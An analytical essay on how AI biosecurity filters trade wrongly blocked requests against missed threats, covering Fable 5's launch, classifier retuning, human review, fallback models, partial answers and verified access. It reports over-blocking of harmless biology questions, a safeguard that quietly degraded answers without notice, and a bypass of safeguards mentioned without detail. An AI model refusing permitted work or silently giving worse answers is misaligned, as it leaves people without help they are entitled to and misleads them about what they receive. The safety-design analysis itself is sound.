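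A developer may also block too much after a disaster, or to avoid blame for one. A single attack carried out with a chatbot's help would have identifiable victims and lead to hearings and lawsuits, but experiments that biologists never ran because a filter refused to help would not. An employee who sets the threshold might reasonably fear the attack more, even if losing the research did more harm.

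Operators raise the threshold in quiet periods in response to complaints about blocked questions, then lower it after an incident in response to blame for the missed threat. Neither pressure depends on whether the filter was too strict or too lenient to begin with, so the two don't necessarily balance.

### Claude Fable 5 at launch

In 2025, Anthropic was trying to make its biology filters "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. When the company launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it instead sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

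Anthropic said it no longer trusted a narrow filter because well-resourced groups might use its models for very risky biological research, and because the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. It outperformed specialized protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

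Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for the launch, concludes that Mythos 5 does not cross the threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also states that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

These are precautionary reasons, but Anthropic also considered the effect on users, since a broad filter let it release the model sooner for everything else.

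The filter was broad partly because of its safety margin. Anthropic illustrates this with a diagram that arranges requests from clearly benign to clearly harmful and marks the boundary beyond which the classifier blocks them. If the classifier were perfectly accurate, the boundary could be exactly where dual-use content begins. Anthropic placed it well inside the benign range, so the filter also blocked requests that were almost certainly harmless. The margin exists because the classifier makes mistakes and because, according to Anthropic, sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

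Users found the results absurd. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch triggered a downgrade to the weaker model. The article says the filters are almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* quotes a joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made", and reports that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

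A critic quoted in The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* argued that people would not accept companies centralizing control over what information the public can have. An Anthropic spokesperson told The Register that the company had made its safeguards too strict and was working to reduce false positives for biological research.

The US government also gave Anthropic a strong incentive to tighten the filter, whether or not the benefits of extra blocking outweighed its drawbacks. A method of bypassing the model's safeguards prompted the government to impose export controls, and Anthropic then suspended access to the model. When access returned on July 1, the model had a new classifier that blocked that method in more than 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

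### The August retuning

On August 6, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with one it had retrained on more detailed rules. Complaints may have sped up the change, but they can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had said at launch that it intended to narrow the filter.

In August, Anthropic reported that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% across its products. In September, it wrote that the classifier fired 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both can be true if such requests made up nearly all the fallbacks at launch. Otherwise, fallbacks on other biology requests must have dropped by a similar proportion, which is hard to reconcile with the decision to keep blocking virology, toxicology and molecular design. The large improvement that a student should notice might be almost absent for a virologist.

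Neither announcement gives a miss rate for the classifier before or after the change. Anthropic reports only that it checked that the new version "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research, which could mean 80% of the time or 99%. The launch system card has a section on robustness tests of the cybersecurity safeguards but no such section for the biology classifier.

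The drop in fallbacks doesn't measure the miss rate. At the low threshold in the earlier example, the filter labels about 4,000 requests, of which 9 or 10 are dangerous. An 85% reduction leaves about 600 labeled requests, which could include all of the dangerous ones or none. The retrained classifier may catch more threats than the old one, as happened when Anthropic improved the prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers.

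Even without a miss rate, one can calculate how many additional misses would cancel the benefit. In the same example, the reduction avoids about 3,400 false positives per million requests. If a missed threat is as bad as 4,200 false positives, the change is worthwhile as long as it adds fewer than about 0.8 missed threats per million requests, so recall can fall from 95% to about 87%. If a missed threat is as bad as 213,000 false positives, even a drop of 0.2 percentage points in recall would outweigh the benefit. A test could detect the larger drop with a few hundred dangerous samples, but would need many thousands to detect the smaller one.

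The retuning clearly helped people who ask everyday questions, but the public doesn't know how it affected safety. Anthropic could publish recall on a fixed set of dangerous requests, before and after a change, without revealing which ones the classifier missed. OpenAI published recall for its ChatGPT agent filter, and Anthropic published the share of attacks that its 2025 classifiers blocked.

Later versions of the model have kept the same basic policy. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September with the retrained biology classifier and continued to direct life sciences research questions to its Opus models. Fable 5.2 followed on November 9, again with what Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls strong biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Fable 5.2's filter still covers "a large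 fraction" of dual-use biology, including drug design, and sends those requests to Opus 5. The page advises against using Fable models for professional biology research.

### The option of not deciding

A filter can defer a question instead of answering it in full or blocking it. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out when a classifier should pass a case on, given a fixed penalty for doing so. Chow's rule is to decide only when the most likely answer has a high enough probability, and otherwise to defer the case, which Chow calls "rejecting" it.

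The same reasoning works with the two error costs of a risk filter. If d is the cost of deferring, the three expected costs are p × C_miss for allowing the request, (1 − p) × C_block for blocking it, and d for deferring it. Deferring is cheapest when

d / C_miss < p < 1 − d / C_block

Adding review gives the filter two thresholds instead of one. Suppose we measure harm in units of five minutes of lost work. A wrong block that loses a biologist a day's work counts as 96 units, a ten-minute review as 2, and a missed threat as 4,200. Without review, the filter should block requests with more than about a 2.2% chance of being dangerous. With review, it should allow requests below about 0.05%, block those above about 98%, and send the rest to a reviewer.

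If deferring a question for review is worse than wrongly blocking it, there is no band of confidence scores in which the filter should defer. When a wrong block wastes only five minutes of a student's time, a ten-minute review takes twice as much time as the mistake it might prevent would waste. Deferral is therefore most useful for questions whose answers matter a lot to the people asking.

### Human review

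The amount of review work depends mainly on the threshold. If each label takes ten minutes to review, the low threshold in the example would require about 670 hours of review per million requests, or 70 hours for each threat caught. The high threshold would require about 18 hours, or two and a half hours for each threat. It therefore makes sense to have a second classifier remove most of the false positives before a person sees them.

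Chow's fixed cost doesn't account for the reviewer's mistakes. A reviewer at the low threshold would see about 420 labelled requests for every dangerous one, and could easily start approving them out of habit. Reviewers also need to understand advanced biology, and even an expert may be unable to tell from the text whether a dual-use request is legitimate. For some requests, the reviewer needs a missing fact more than expert judgment. In the test of ChemGuard-MS, for example, the filter held many harmless chemistry requests only because someone had to check a compound's records.

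Reviewing a conversation after the model has answered avoids the delay, but it can't prevent the user from seeing the answer. It is still useful for spotting a pattern across many conversations and suspending an account. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, business customers will keep their own data and, by default, do any human review themselves. Anthropic designed this to protect privacy, but the review is less effective if the person misusing the model can influence it.

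### Fallback

Falling back to a weaker model is quicker than review and costs the operator little. It makes false positives less harmful, but it also reduces the benefit of a correct label, because a malicious user still gets the weaker model's answer.

Suppose a harmless user loses a tenth as much when the filter falls back to a weaker model as when it blocks the request, and a malicious user gets half as much help from the weaker model as from a full answer. With C_miss at 4,200 and C_block at 1, the filter should allow requests whose probability of being malicious is below about 0.005%, use the fallback between 0.005% and 0.04%, and block above that. If the weaker model gives a malicious user 90% as much help, the fallback range disappears. A fallback is worth having only if harmless users keep a larger share of the answer's value than malicious users do.

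Everyday medical questions probably meet this condition, since the fallback model did nearly as well as Fable 5 on the medical licensing exam. Professional biologists are harder to help with a fallback model, because they often want the same advanced abilities that make the stronger model dangerous.

The protection a fallback gives depends on the gap in capability between the two models. The estimates of 15 and 8.4 working days suggest that Opus 5.5 provides a little over half as much help as Mythos 5.2. The gap was much smaller in a protein-design test reported in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, where Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% without safeguards. Neither comparison measures weapons work, and Fable's current fallback for biology is the older Opus 5. Opus 5 also has its own filter, which can block a request that Fable has passed on. If the fallback model improves faster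 than the main one, the operator will have to rely more on that second filter.

Fallbacks also have several practical costs. Anthropic lists some of them:

- After a fallback, the rest of the conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back. If the original request is still in the conversation, switching back may trigger another fallback.
- The filter checks files, search results and stored memory as well as messages, so text that the user didn't write can trigger it.
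- Developers who use the API get no fallback unless they set one up.
- Anthropic charges for biology requests that the filter blocks before the model has written anything, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. An honest user pays for a false positive too.

Changing models mid-project also makes researchers' results harder to reproduce. IntuitionLabs (2026) recommends recording the exact model and every fallback, and repeating any analysis that matters.

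### Partial answers

A model can also answer the general part of a question and leave out the details needed to act on the answer. A history student asking about a chemical attack or a parent asking about toothpaste would lose nothing, but a chemist who needs the missing details would find the answer little more useful than a refusal. The model has to judge correctly which details matter, and a user may be able to combine several incomplete answers into a complete one.

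A partial answer should include a plain notice that something is missing, because it is worse if the user doesn't know. Anthropic learned this from a different part of Fable 5's safeguards, which at launch quietly gave worse answers to people who asked for help developing advanced language models. Understanding AI describes an intense backlash, including one writer's complaint that a model that does this without notice is "categorically misaligned". Within days, Anthropic changed the safeguard to a fallback that users could see. Quietly worse answers would be more dangerous in medicine, where a doctor might act on an incomplete list of drug interactions.

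### Access for verified professionals

Fallbacks and partial answers don't resolve the conflict over professional biology, because they give the filter no information about who is asking. Verification provides that information and lowers a, the factor in C_miss for the chance that the person means harm and can act. If verified users are 100 times less likely than others to misuse an answer, C_miss falls from 4,200 to 42, and the best threshold rises from 0.024% to about 2.3%.

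Since at least 2025, Anthropic has on a small scale let some users work without its chemical and biological classifiers. It vetted them manually, checking whether each user's organization was legitimate, whether it followed Anthropic's policies, and how well it protected its information. Security matters because a stolen account would give an outsider the same access.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals wider access. Participants can use Mythos models with safeguards meant for life sciences research and development, while the other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by August 2026. In September, the program was still invitation-only, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations. By November, Anthropic had expanded the program, and organizations doing beneficial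 biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2.

For a biologist at a large institute, this could remove most of the harm from over-blocking. A student, an independent researcher or a small laboratory abroad may have good reasons to ask about virology but find it much harder to qualify, because they have no institution that can easily vouch for them. Vetting also takes staff time and delays the work. An operator that approves only well-known institutions will reduce the staff time and delays, but will exclude many of the people whom the filter wrongly blocks.

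Verification also protects least against the people Anthropic worries about most. It should stop nearly all amateurs, who have no laboratory and no scientific record. A state weapons program may have both, and its staff may also do legitimate research. Scientific credentials don't rule out misuse, as the case of the scientists whom Anthropic blocked in September 2026 shows. A higher u may also offset some of the reduction in a, because verified users get more help from a more capable model.

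Monitoring can reduce this risk. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to check for misuse. An operator can also limit each participant to the kinds of work in their application, so that a laboratory approved for designing cancer drugs doesn't automatically get help with dangerous viruses.
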